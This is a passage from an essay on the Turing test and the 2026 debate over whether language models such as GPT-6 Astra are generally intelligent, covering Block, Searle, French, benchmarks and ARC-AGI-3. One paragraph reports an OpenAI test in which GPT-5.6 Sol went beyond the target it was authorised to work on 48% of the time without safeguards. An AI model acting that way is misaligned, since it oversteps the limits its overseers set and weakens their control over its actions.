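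None of this weakens Block's argument, because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody says, then every conceivable thing with that capacity must be intelligent, including things that physics rules out, so one conceivable exception refutes the definition. Block compares it to a definition of life that accidentally included paper clips, which we could reject without having a better one.

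Most people who care about the test want to know what to believe about an actual machine that has passed. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber asks how long a test a memorizing machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. An estimate based on the age of the universe gives one limit, and the time that signals take to travel gives a shorter one. A machine that has to reply within ten seconds cannot consult a memory more than five light-seconds away, because the signal has to get there and back. Doubling the time makes the reachable space eight times as large, but doubling the length of a conversation squares the number of conversations the machine must store, so the storage it needs soon exceeds the storage it can reach. In his summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber puts the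 limit at a few seconds and says that a test that short "is no Turing Test at all".

Elsewhere Shieber uses this to reconcile the two sides. He accepts that passing does not logically entail intelligence, since Block's machine is conceivable. But he argues that we can use the test to find out whether the extra conditions for intelligence hold, if we settle for statistical proof and assume that the machine could physically exist. We accept such proof in most of life. For example, a bank accepts a customer's password even though a thief could conceivably have guessed it.

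Block anticipated part of this reply. Followers of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon might add to the definition of intelligence that a machine must avoid an explosion of possibilities. Block answers that anyone who adds this has conceded his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He is right, but the concession does little to weaken the case for the test. Even if inner workings matter to what intelligence is, a long conversation can be good evidence about them. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disagrees with him more strongly, arguing that his machine lacks intelligence because of how it uses language rather than because of its inner processes.

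Shieber's result applies to the machines that have passed. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is far too small for a list of 10⁴⁰ replies, so the model must be generating its answers by some more compact method. That method may still be shallow. Block himself suggested a hybrid of a fairly small stock of prepared conversations and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's, and thought it might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. Physics rules out the complete table, but only hard and varied questions can rule out a very large bag of tricks.

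### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against the test is in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). The philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in strings of symbols that, unknown to him, are questions. He looks up the shapes in his book, follows the instructions and passes back other strings, which are good answers. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, yet Searle doesn't understand a word. He argues that a computer running a program also manipulates symbols by their shape according to rules, so if he doesn't come to understand Chinese by running the program, neither does the computer.

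The usual answer is the systems reply. Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the symbols, much as a single region is only part of a brain. His ignorance of Chinese proves nothing about whether the whole system understands it, and perhaps it does.

Searle responds by supposing that the man memorises the rules and symbols, leaves the room and does all the work in his head. The man would then contain the entire system, Searle argues, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply answer that there could be two sets of abilities in one head. The man couldn't say in English what his last Chinese conversation was about, but he would produce a correct summary if asked in Chinese. The two sides disagree about whether anything in him understands that summary, and the thought experiment alone can't settle it. Our intuitions about him may also be unreliable,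 because the rule book he memorises would probably fill a library.

Both sides accept that the answers in Searle's story are good, and for general intelligence this matters more than what they disagree about. If a Chinese hospital sent difficult cases through the slot, it would get back sound advice, and the patients would recover whether or not anyone in the room understood the diagnosis. Searle grants this competence in order to argue about understanding. Someone can accept his whole argument and still believe that a machine will one day do all the intellectual work that people do.

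Searle's argument would bear on competence if a lack of understanding led to mistakes. People often suspect that a system without real understanding will fail at something unfamiliar. That may be true of a given machine, but a good judge could then find the failure in its answers, and the machine would differ from Searle's room, whose answers are as good as a native speaker's.

### Judges who see a mind where there is none

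Block had another objection, which doesn't depend on an imaginary machine. He recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked her boss to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. If people are that easily fooled, a cleverer but equally mindless program may fool nearly everyone. A judge's success also depends on how suspicious he is and how much he knows about machines, so it would be silly to let his verdict define intelligence. Judges can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style.

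The philosopher Keith Gunderson parodied the test in 1964 with a toe-stepping game. The interrogator puts a foot through an opening in a wall, somebody on the other side steps on it, and the interrogator has to work out whether it was a man or a woman. Gunderson then replaces one of the players with a box that drops a rock on the toe. If the interrogator does no better than before, we would learn only that two different causes can feel the same, not that rocks can do what people do. Gunderson also objected that success at one game is too little evidence of thinking, which involves far more than any single performance.

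Gunderson is right that matching an effect doesn't mean matching its cause. But a conversation can carry far more information than a squashed toe, which carries almost none. Turing chose questions and answers because they suit "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", so the interrogator can ask for any of thousands of performances instead of just one. The parody is strongest as an objection to short, shallow conversations, because they give the interrogator as little evidence as the rock does.

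By 1995, people were running the test as an annual competition, the Loebner Prize. That year, the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford attacked the test in a talk called *The Turing Test Considered Harmful*. According to Gonçalves, they objected that the test is biased towards one species and circular, because nobody can define "human conversational competence" except as whatever it takes to pass. The same program, PC Therapist, won the competition in each of its first three years, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky publicly urged Hugh Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize".

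Gonçalves replies that the demand for language came from Turing's opponents. Turing had been content to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence until Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi raised their objections in 1949. His critics found chess unimpressive because it follows rules, so he offered a test of conversation, which they considered properly human. This explains well why Turing chose conversation, but it doesn't answer the charge of circularity. A simpler answer is that the test is circular only if we use it to define intelligence. We can instead treat passing as evidence of intelligence, just as a doctor can treat a fever as evidence of infection without defining infection as fever.

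Turing also knew that people imagine minds in machines. Gonçalves quotes his 1948 remark that playing chess against a simple program gives "a definite feeling" of competing against something alive. The three-party form partly protects against this, because a judge who sees a mind in everything will see one in the human witness too and still has to choose between them. Jones and Bergen make the same point about tricks of style. A machine that reaches 50% has to seem more human than about half of the people it competes with, which is harder than just seeming human.

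Gullible judges therefore don't guarantee that the machine will pass, but they make the result less informative. If a judge can't tell good reasoning from confident chatter, reasoning well doesn't improve the machine's chances. The judges who took ELIZA for a human because it was rude weren't fools, but their choice didn't measure intelligence.

### Questions that only a human could answer

The objections so far suggest that the test is too easy. Other critics have complained that it is too hard, or at least that it rejects intelligent machines for irrelevant reasons. Turing thought this objection was very strong. A man who tried to pass as a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he can't think. Likewise, a machine might think in its own way but be hopeless at imitating a man. Turing answered that we needn't worry about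 this objection if a machine does pass the test.

The cognitive scientist Robert French developed the complaint in a 1990 paper, *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. He imagines an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls. Two local philosophers, trying to define flight, propose that a thing flies if nobody can distinguish it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters, bats and beetles all fail. The philosophers have mistaken a reasonable test of whether something flies like a seagull for a test of whether it flies at all.

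French then describes questions that would expose almost any machine. A judge could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, whether "Flugly" would suit a glamorous film star better than a child's teddy bear, or how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. People have never heard the invented words, but their answers tend to agree because the sounds remind them of "ugly", "flub", "snuggly" and other associations built up over a lifetime. The judge would put the questions to a sample of people beforehand, then check whether the machine's ratings matched theirs. French argued that only something that had lived a human life would have the right associations. Kabbach reports his conclusion that a machine could not pass unless it had come to know the world as people do.

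Language models have undermined the second part of this argument. They have not eaten breakfast or owned a teddy bear, but they learned from a vast amount of writing by people who have, and that writing contains much of the web of associations. The San Diego judges were least accurate when they asked about human experiences. The model's difficulties among Finnish climbers suggest that French's claim holds up better in narrower communities. A judge who prepared questions in French's way, with a sample of human answers for comparison, might also catch today's models. None of the San Diego judges had such a sample.

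The seagull argument does not depend on any of this. A machine that gave strange ratings to cereal names would reveal that it wasn't human, but it might still be an excellent engineer. Failing such questions is no evidence against general intelligence. Answering them as a human would is little evidence for it, except that it shows the machine has absorbed a great deal about human life.

Kabbach argues that Turing was aiming at the intelligence of an average person, which is even more specific than human intelligence. He quotes a remark Turing reportedly made at Bell Laboratories in 1943, that he was not interested in a powerful brain, only in "a *mediocre* brain, something like the President of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company". On this reading, a machine must make the same kinds of mistakes as ordinary people to pass. In Kabbach's example, a machine that never misspelled a word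 would give itself away because real writers make spelling mistakes, and one that misspelled words at random would be just as easy to spot.

Kabbach distinguishes artificial intelligence, in Turing's sense of a model of the ordinary mind, from what he calls artificial smartness, which aims for correct and exceptional performance. Companies want smartness because few customers will pay for a machine that makes mistakes. He therefore thought models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass the test, though he allowed that developers could train them to make convincing mistakes. In the San Diego experiments, GPT-4.5 passed reliably, but only with its persona, which supports Kabbach's distinction more than his prediction.

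Kabbach gives other reasons why the average is an odd target. Nobody is exactly average, and witnesses in a contest to seem human act as they think a normal person should, rather than as they normally would. A machine that imitates them well has learned how people act when someone doubts they are human.

### The ceiling

A test of imitation cannot measure ability above the level of the person the machine is imitating. Turing's machine had to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. A machine that could translate a page into forty languages in a second, or prove a theorem that had defeated every mathematician, would have to hide those abilities too.

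Two machines might therefore score the same even if one is vastly more capable. In the three-party form, a machine that perfectly imitates the human witnesses would win half of its games, whether it had the abilities of an ordinary adult or could outthink every scientist alive. A win rate above 50% does not indicate higher intelligence either, since GPT-4.5 achieved one by playing an introverted teenager.

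Experimenters can raise the ceiling by choosing more skilled witnesses. If the human witness and the judge are both professional mathematicians, the machine must do real mathematics to compete. But it must work at roughly the witness's speed and standard, and a proof beyond any living mathematician would reveal that it is a machine. A chess rating has no such limit, because a program that beats the world champion gets a higher rating. If we tracked AI by Turing test win rates alone, the rates would level off near 50% even while the machines kept improving.

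A machine that fakes mistakes to seem human also has to know which mistakes are plausible. It must know that people forget the capital of Australia more often than the capital of France, that a tired adult may slip when carrying a digit, and that a 19-year-old might never have heard of a famous politician from the 1970s. A less capable machine might lack this knowledge of people. A pass therefore shows that some of a machine's abilities reach a minimum level, but not how far they extend beyond it. A very capable machine could easily fail if it had no interest in pretending to be human or no practice at it.

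### Intelligence or humanlikeness?

Jones and Bergen suggest that these difficulties go away if we treat the test as a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct measure of intelligence. In 1950, intelligence was the most obvious thing that machines lacked, so testing whether a machine seemed human in effect tested whether it seemed intelligent. Computers have since become good at chess and arithmetic, and judges now look for other traits to tell humans from machines.

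Their own results are good evidence for this view. A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing its knowledge or reasoning ability. GPT-4o without a persona did about as well as ELIZA, a keyword-matching program from the 1960s, even though GPT-4o can write programs and summarise legal documents and is far more competent. The win rate is therefore a poor measure of competence.

Passing the test takes some intelligence. A system with very little ability could not keep up an open conversation for long, and ELIZA lost more than three-quarters of its games. Beyond a certain level, though, more intelligence does not bring more wins, and the outcome depends on the machine's manner. Jones and Bergen conclude that no single test of intelligence could be decisive and that the Turing test should be considered alongside other kinds of evidence. They see one advantage in having a human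 judge, who can follow up a weak answer or change the subject, whereas the usual benchmarks set fixed questions that a model may have seen in training.

Gonçalves offers the fullest recent defence of Turing, and much of it argues that Turing did not propose the kind of contest people now run. Gonçalves reads the imitation game as a thought experiment that Turing used to show that digital computers could in principle imitate anything people counted as intelligent. He thinks this is why the game's details keep changing throughout the 1950 paper. Gonçalves blames Weizenbaum for turning a question about what machines could learn into a question about how easily people are fooled. Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of AI, took from the game a description of what their field was trying to achieve, and never planned to run it.

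This defence is somewhat awkward because Turing also wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes the experiment to be building a machine that can learn to answer unrestricted questions as a person would. Even on that reading, someone would have to check whether the machine had learned to do this, and the check would look much like a Turing test.

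Gonçalves also warns against the "AI effect", the habit of saying that a task requires intelligence until a machine can do it and then deciding that it never did. He asks who would have claimed, before language models, that learning and using language requires no intelligence. This is a fair challenge to anyone who once regarded the test as decisive and lost interest when machines passed. The challenge has less force against Gunderson, Block and French, who can't have invented their objections to explain away a result because they published them decades before any machine came close to passing.

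He values a pass for what it taught researchers rather than for what it proves about minds. He argues that it showed that learning systems generalise markedly better once they have enough data and computing power, and that a machine can master language from patterns of use without anyone writing down the rules. Both discoveries are about how to build capable machines and would still be worth having if Searle were right about understanding.

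### What a pass is evidence for

The value of a pass as evidence of general intelligence depends on a ratio:

chance that a generally intelligent machine passes ÷ chance that a less general machine passes

If generally intelligent machines are no more likely to pass a test than other machines, a pass is no evidence of general intelligence. Suppose that half of all generally intelligent machines would pass a certain test, because the rest would be too honest or too strange, and that 40% of machines that are only good at small talk would pass too. The intelligent machines are then 1.25 times as likely to pass, and someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a machine was generally intelligent should raise that only to about 56% after a pass. If a more demanding test passed the same half of the intelligent machines but only 1% of the others, the ratio would be 50, and the same person should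 move to 98%. These numbers are invented, but they show why arguments about the test so often go unresolved. Dennett had the more demanding kind of test in mind, while most of the experiments have been closer to the first kind.

Length affects the ratio because it gives the judge more chances to find a gap. In the five-minute games in San Diego, the typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge. In the fifteen-minute games it had 22, and at the same pace an hour would allow about 88. If a machine would fail one question in ten, and the judge noticed every failure, the chance of exposing it would be as follows:

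| Length of conversation | Messages from the judge | Chance of exposing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 34% |
| 15 minutes | 11 | 69% |
| 1 hour | 44 | 99% |

These figures overstate how well judges would do, because they assume that every message tests something different. If only one message in four does, an hour-long game tests no more than the fifteen-minute game in the table, and a five-minute game contains only one real question. That may be why tripling the time made so little difference in San Diego. Extra time helps judges who are looking for gaps much more than those who make small talk.

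The choice of judges matters for the same reason. A doctor can tell whether an answer about drug doses is right, while a layman can tell only whether it sounds right. Passing with ordinary judges is therefore good evidence that a machine can talk like an ordinary person about ordinary things. If specialists each questioned the machine on their own subject and compared it with a human specialist, passing would be evidence of competence in those subjects. Judges who know the usual weaknesses of language models would also test the machine where it is most likely to sound more capable than it is. But they would have to ignore signs such as unusual punctuation, which may identify a machine without showing that it lacks ability.

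The passes so far are strong evidence that a machine can hold an informal conversation, draw on wide knowledge of everyday life and stay in character when given suitable instructions. These are considerable abilities that no machine had in 1950. The passes are weaker evidence of expert knowledge or careful reasoning, because few judges asked for either.

Even the best judge cannot test some abilities through conversation alone. A five-minute chat is too short for a task that takes a week, and a machine can claim to have run a laboratory or raised a child without having done so. Turing let witnesses brag as much as they liked about their charms, strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". He made that rule to exclude physical traits from the game, but it also excludes most of the work that people do.

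## Is today's AI generally intelligent?

A conversation leaves many abilities untested, so anyone who claims that AI is generally intelligent needs other evidence as well. Chen, Belkin and colleagues offered some in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) and concluded that language models already had general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. One of them, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who worked on the San Diego Turing tests. Critics replied in *Nature* and elsewhere, and the argument intensified again in September when OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

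### The case that AGI has arrived

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one "that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Such a system needs both breadth, meaning ability in areas as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each area. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but argue, in passages that appear in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, people clearly have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator clearly lacks it despite being better than people at arithmetic.

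They then reject four requirements that people often add. General intelligence does not require perfection, because experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It does not require mastery of everything, because no individual can do every cognitive task. A machine need not think as people do, since the human brain is only one possible design, and it need not surpass people, since that would be superintelligence. Most of these arguments rest on the principle that if a standard would disqualify nearly every person, we can't fairly use it to deny that a machine is generally intelligent.

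Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes the argument's three tiers of evidence. A system at the Turing-test tier can read, write and hold an adequate conversation, as GPT-4.5 did when it passed for human. A system at the expert tier performs at gold-medal standard in academic olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and handles creative and practical tasks competently. A system at the superhuman tier makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his co-authors hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third because few people reach it.

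The last step in Chen and colleagues' argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Like Turing, they point out that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour. If a stranger solved olympiad problems, drafted a sound contract and gave good advice about a family quarrel, we would conclude that she was generally intelligent. It would seem absurd to suggest that she had memorised all of it. Chen and colleagues think we should draw the same conclusion about a model with a similar record. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

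That comparison is weaker evidence of the models' general intelligence than it seems, because abilities that usually go together in people may not go together in a machine. For example, none of the three tiers, as Johnson describes them, tests memory directly.

### Replies to the main objections

Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. If that were all they did, they should fail on truly new problems. This objection can therefore be tested, and the case for AGI is strongest here. Olympiad organisers write new problems every year, so a model can't do well just by remembering old solutions. The new problems do resemble old ones, and critics can say that models exploit this. But the parrot comparison explains less of a model's performance as the model solves more kinds of new problem.

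Another objection is that the models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things behave. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On this view, a system has a world model if it can say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete and how a thick carpet would change the result. The philosopher Ali Hasan objects in the comments at Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room, which the article doesn't address. He has a point about understanding, but correct predictions are what we need for competence.

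A child can learn a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs vast amounts of data. The reply to this objection is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This is true of a skill somebody already has, but it is less convincing about general intelligence, which includes dealing with new tasks. A system that needs a million examples of each new task is of little use when only five exist. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes a stronger version of the objection to the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued that with enough training data, developers can produce skill without producing any general ability to reason.

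The article's argument that intelligence doesn't require a body is weaker. Chen and his co-authors point out that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They say that requiring a body reflects a bias towards human beings. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, notes that they had defined general intelligence by what humans can do, some of which involves movement. They could restrict the definition to tasks that need no body, but then they would have to admit that they had narrowed it.

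They also concede that models do not form independent goals or start work unprompted. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner replies that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals in new situations and pursue them as conditions change, and that the article gives no real argument against this. He is right that the oracle comparison only restates their position. But he doesn't show that goals are necessary either, and both sides agree about what the models do.

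The article answers the objection that models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, by saying that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi responds that models make completely different mistakes from people. This difference affects how far we can rely on them. If an accountant is tired on Fridays, her colleagues can anticipate her errors and check for them. If a model answers a difficult tax question correctly and then invents a simple date, the people using it don't know where to look for errors.

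### Should we judge machines and people alike?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, rejects the idea that the same behaviour should count equally for people and machines. He argues that a quick look is usually enough to tell that fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but it would not be enough if we learned that many people had spent years making convincing fakes and that the store might stock them. Similarly, we know that a human brain produces a person's good answers and that engineers built the language model. Maudlin thinks that taking this into account is sound reasoning rather than bias.

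He is right that background knowledge should affect the inference, but it mostly raises the amount of evidence we need. A shopper who suspects a fake can cut the fruit open, and a sceptic can test a model in many more ways than she would test a person. Maudlin goes further, saying that no output could be enough, because Block's look-up table could produce it too. When another commenter presses him, he says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

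Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, gives another reason for treating people and language models differently. Engineers trained language models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain their output, whereas we have no such alternative explanation for people's intelligent behaviour. To establish AGI, Vannacci says, we would need evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

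No computer program could meet this demand, because its mechanism accounts for everything it does. If neuroscientists explained every human sentence in terms of firing neurons, we wouldn't conclude that people aren't intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also tells us very little about how it solves a particular geometry problem. Leon Bergen says in Johnson's article that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

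Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does rather than what it is made of. Like Searle's argument, this point is about whether the models think rather than which tasks they can do.

### High scores and flexible ability

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus challenge the claim about tasks in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in *Nature*. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of claims about language models. The three authors argue that a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and that developers often train models on the benchmark itself or on similar material. A high score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model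 performs when conditions or goals change.

They also accuse their opponents of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. But that definition sets no threshold, so it can't show that today's systems fall short. They are also a little unfair to present the article in *Nature* as treating success on the Turing test as evidence of AGI, because the test is only the lowest of the article's three tiers of evidence.

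Their argument about hidden processes uses a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons then sorted pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't imply that a pigeon can reason flexibly about anything else. That is surely correct, but we know pigeons' limits from watching them fail at other things. The example is therefore a good argument for testing a system more widely, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence.

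They give two examples of such wider testing. In a 2025 study of medical AI, Gu and colleagues found that models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. If a model can diagnose a patient without the information a doctor would need, it has probably found a shortcut in the test. In another 2025 study, Loru and colleagues had people and language models judge the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two often agreed on the final rating, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a firm answer.

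These findings are the most persuasive in the essay because they show that a model can score well and still have poor judgment. But the researchers tested the models in 2025, and newer models may not have the same faults. The only way to find out is to repeat the studies with newer models.

The economic evidence is less persuasive. The essay cites analyses from 2023 to show that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs. It also cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms had seen meaningful returns. The 2023 analyses are too old to be much evidence about Astra. Productivity also depends on prices, laws and how quickly firms reorganise, so even a very able system might change it slowly.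 *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, itself warns that its score does not directly predict automation or economic effects.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Newer results partly contradict this. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Astra can therefore handle some long tasks, but it failed more than half of the multi-step workflows, and an employee with that record would need close supervision.

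The complaint that models lack persistent goals also needs qualification. OpenAI tested whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The older model could evidently pursue a goal further than anyone had asked, but people gave it that goal, so the result doesn't show that it forms its own goals.

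The essay dismisses the proofs that models had found for some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It cites the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the models had mainly searched through existing techniques and recombined them quickly. That may be a fair description, but hardly any well-educated adult could have produced those proofs by any method. Tao's view is a reason to doubt that the models were great mathematicians, but general intelligence doesn't require being a great mathematician.

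### Measuring ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* replaces much of this argument with measurement. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results by studying which skills tend to go together. They divide general intelligence into ten broad abilities worth up to 10 points each, so the total is a percentage. They leave out physical skills and don't expect one system to have the combined knowledge of all educated people.

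| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but three of the abilities did not improve. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which covers questions such as "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" They also scored zero on parts of other abilities. Of the 10 points for memory retrieval, 4 are for avoiding hallucinations, and neither model got any of them. GPT-5 also got nothing for visual reasoning, which includes working out how a shape would look when rotated or folded.

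A total score can make a serious gap look minor. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, which sounds close to human level. But it would remember nothing from previous days, so it could not learn a customer's preferences or get better at a job from one week to the next unless someone gave it notes to read each morning.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes issue with adding up the ten scores in this way, since a simple average lets a strength in one ability compensate for the lack of another. One familiar alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

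geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

Here each s is the fraction of the points that the system earned for one ability. GPT-5 earned no points for memory storage, which makes the whole product zero, so it scores 0% instead of 57%. If it earned one point out of ten for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump to about 49%, while its simple average would rise only to 58%. Neither average is a natural measure of how close GPT-5 is to human level. The choice between them depends on whether we think strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

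It is debatable whether a lack of memory rules out general intelligence. In the discussion at Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory. He doesn't think such deficits mean that someone is not generally intelligent. If a woman could no longer form lasting memories, we would say that she couldn't do most jobs, but not that she had lost her general intelligence. This suggests that general intelligence and the ability to do human work are separate standards.

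The framework's official website gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not for 2026 models, so we can infer little about Astra from the 57%. The framework specifies tasks that people assess by hand, so applying it to a new model takes some effort. This format makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact questions, but it also makes the scores depend more on the assessors' judgment.

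### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue mainly that models do not generalise reliably to unfamiliar situations. The best test of this since then is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a system into a small turn-based game with no instructions, and the system must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all the games. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the better of two leading models scored 0.43%.

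Astra did far better. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness (a harness is the software that connects a model to a task). The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It treats every model alike, so it is better for comparing companies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. It does this with features that OpenAI designed, so it shows what Astra can do with its own company's memory tools.

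Keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra more than extra reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter, which preserves that reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even when ARC Prize turned its reasoning effort off. With the Standard harness, its best score was 62.7%. A person playing a new game also remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, so the higher score is legitimate. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without this help.

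Astra solved the games and learned them quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions a typical successful player needed on each level. Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize says in its analysis that it had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it succeeded. The result greatly weakens the claim that language models can't deal with anything new. It also weakens the objection about learning from few examples, at least for learning within a game, though Astra needed an enormous amount of training before it could play.

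ARC Prize nevertheless said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. By its definition, an AGI must be able to learn every skill that people can learn, and as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of that, since its games have fixed rules and definite goals, while real work often has neither. A manager who has to improve staff morale doesn't know exactly what would count as success, and the same action may work one day and fail the next. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

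Whether Astra is more efficient than people depends on whether we count moves or money. It used fewer moves, but its 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less cautious. At the launch, he said that in a few years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and "it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Astra's scores on office tasks fall far short of showing that it meets this definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of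 its published figures after the launch.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model itself impressive and is delighted that it builds symbolic world models, which he had long said AI would need. (Astra's notes on the games were a compact code recording the objects, the rules and the planned moves.) Marcus thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

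Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had already helped write *A Definition of AGI* and several of the ten criteria look more like superintelligence. The complaint has some force, because failing a test that requires achievements hardly any person could match doesn't show that a system is below human level. But Astra would not automatically meet the earlier definition, which also requires long-term memory and accurate recall.

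### Why there may be no moment of arrival

People disagree about when AGI arrives partly because a machine's abilities don't arrive together. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics while it had none for storing memories. We can ask how many of the ten abilities it had at human level, but the answer depends on how strict we are:

| Points required for each ability | Abilities GPT-5 has |
|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 2 |
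| 7 out of 10 | 4 |
| 5 out of 10 | 5 |
| 4 out of 10 | 8 |

Someone who defines AGI as having most of the ten abilities could therefore say in 2025 either that it had arrived or that it was far away, without disputing any test results.

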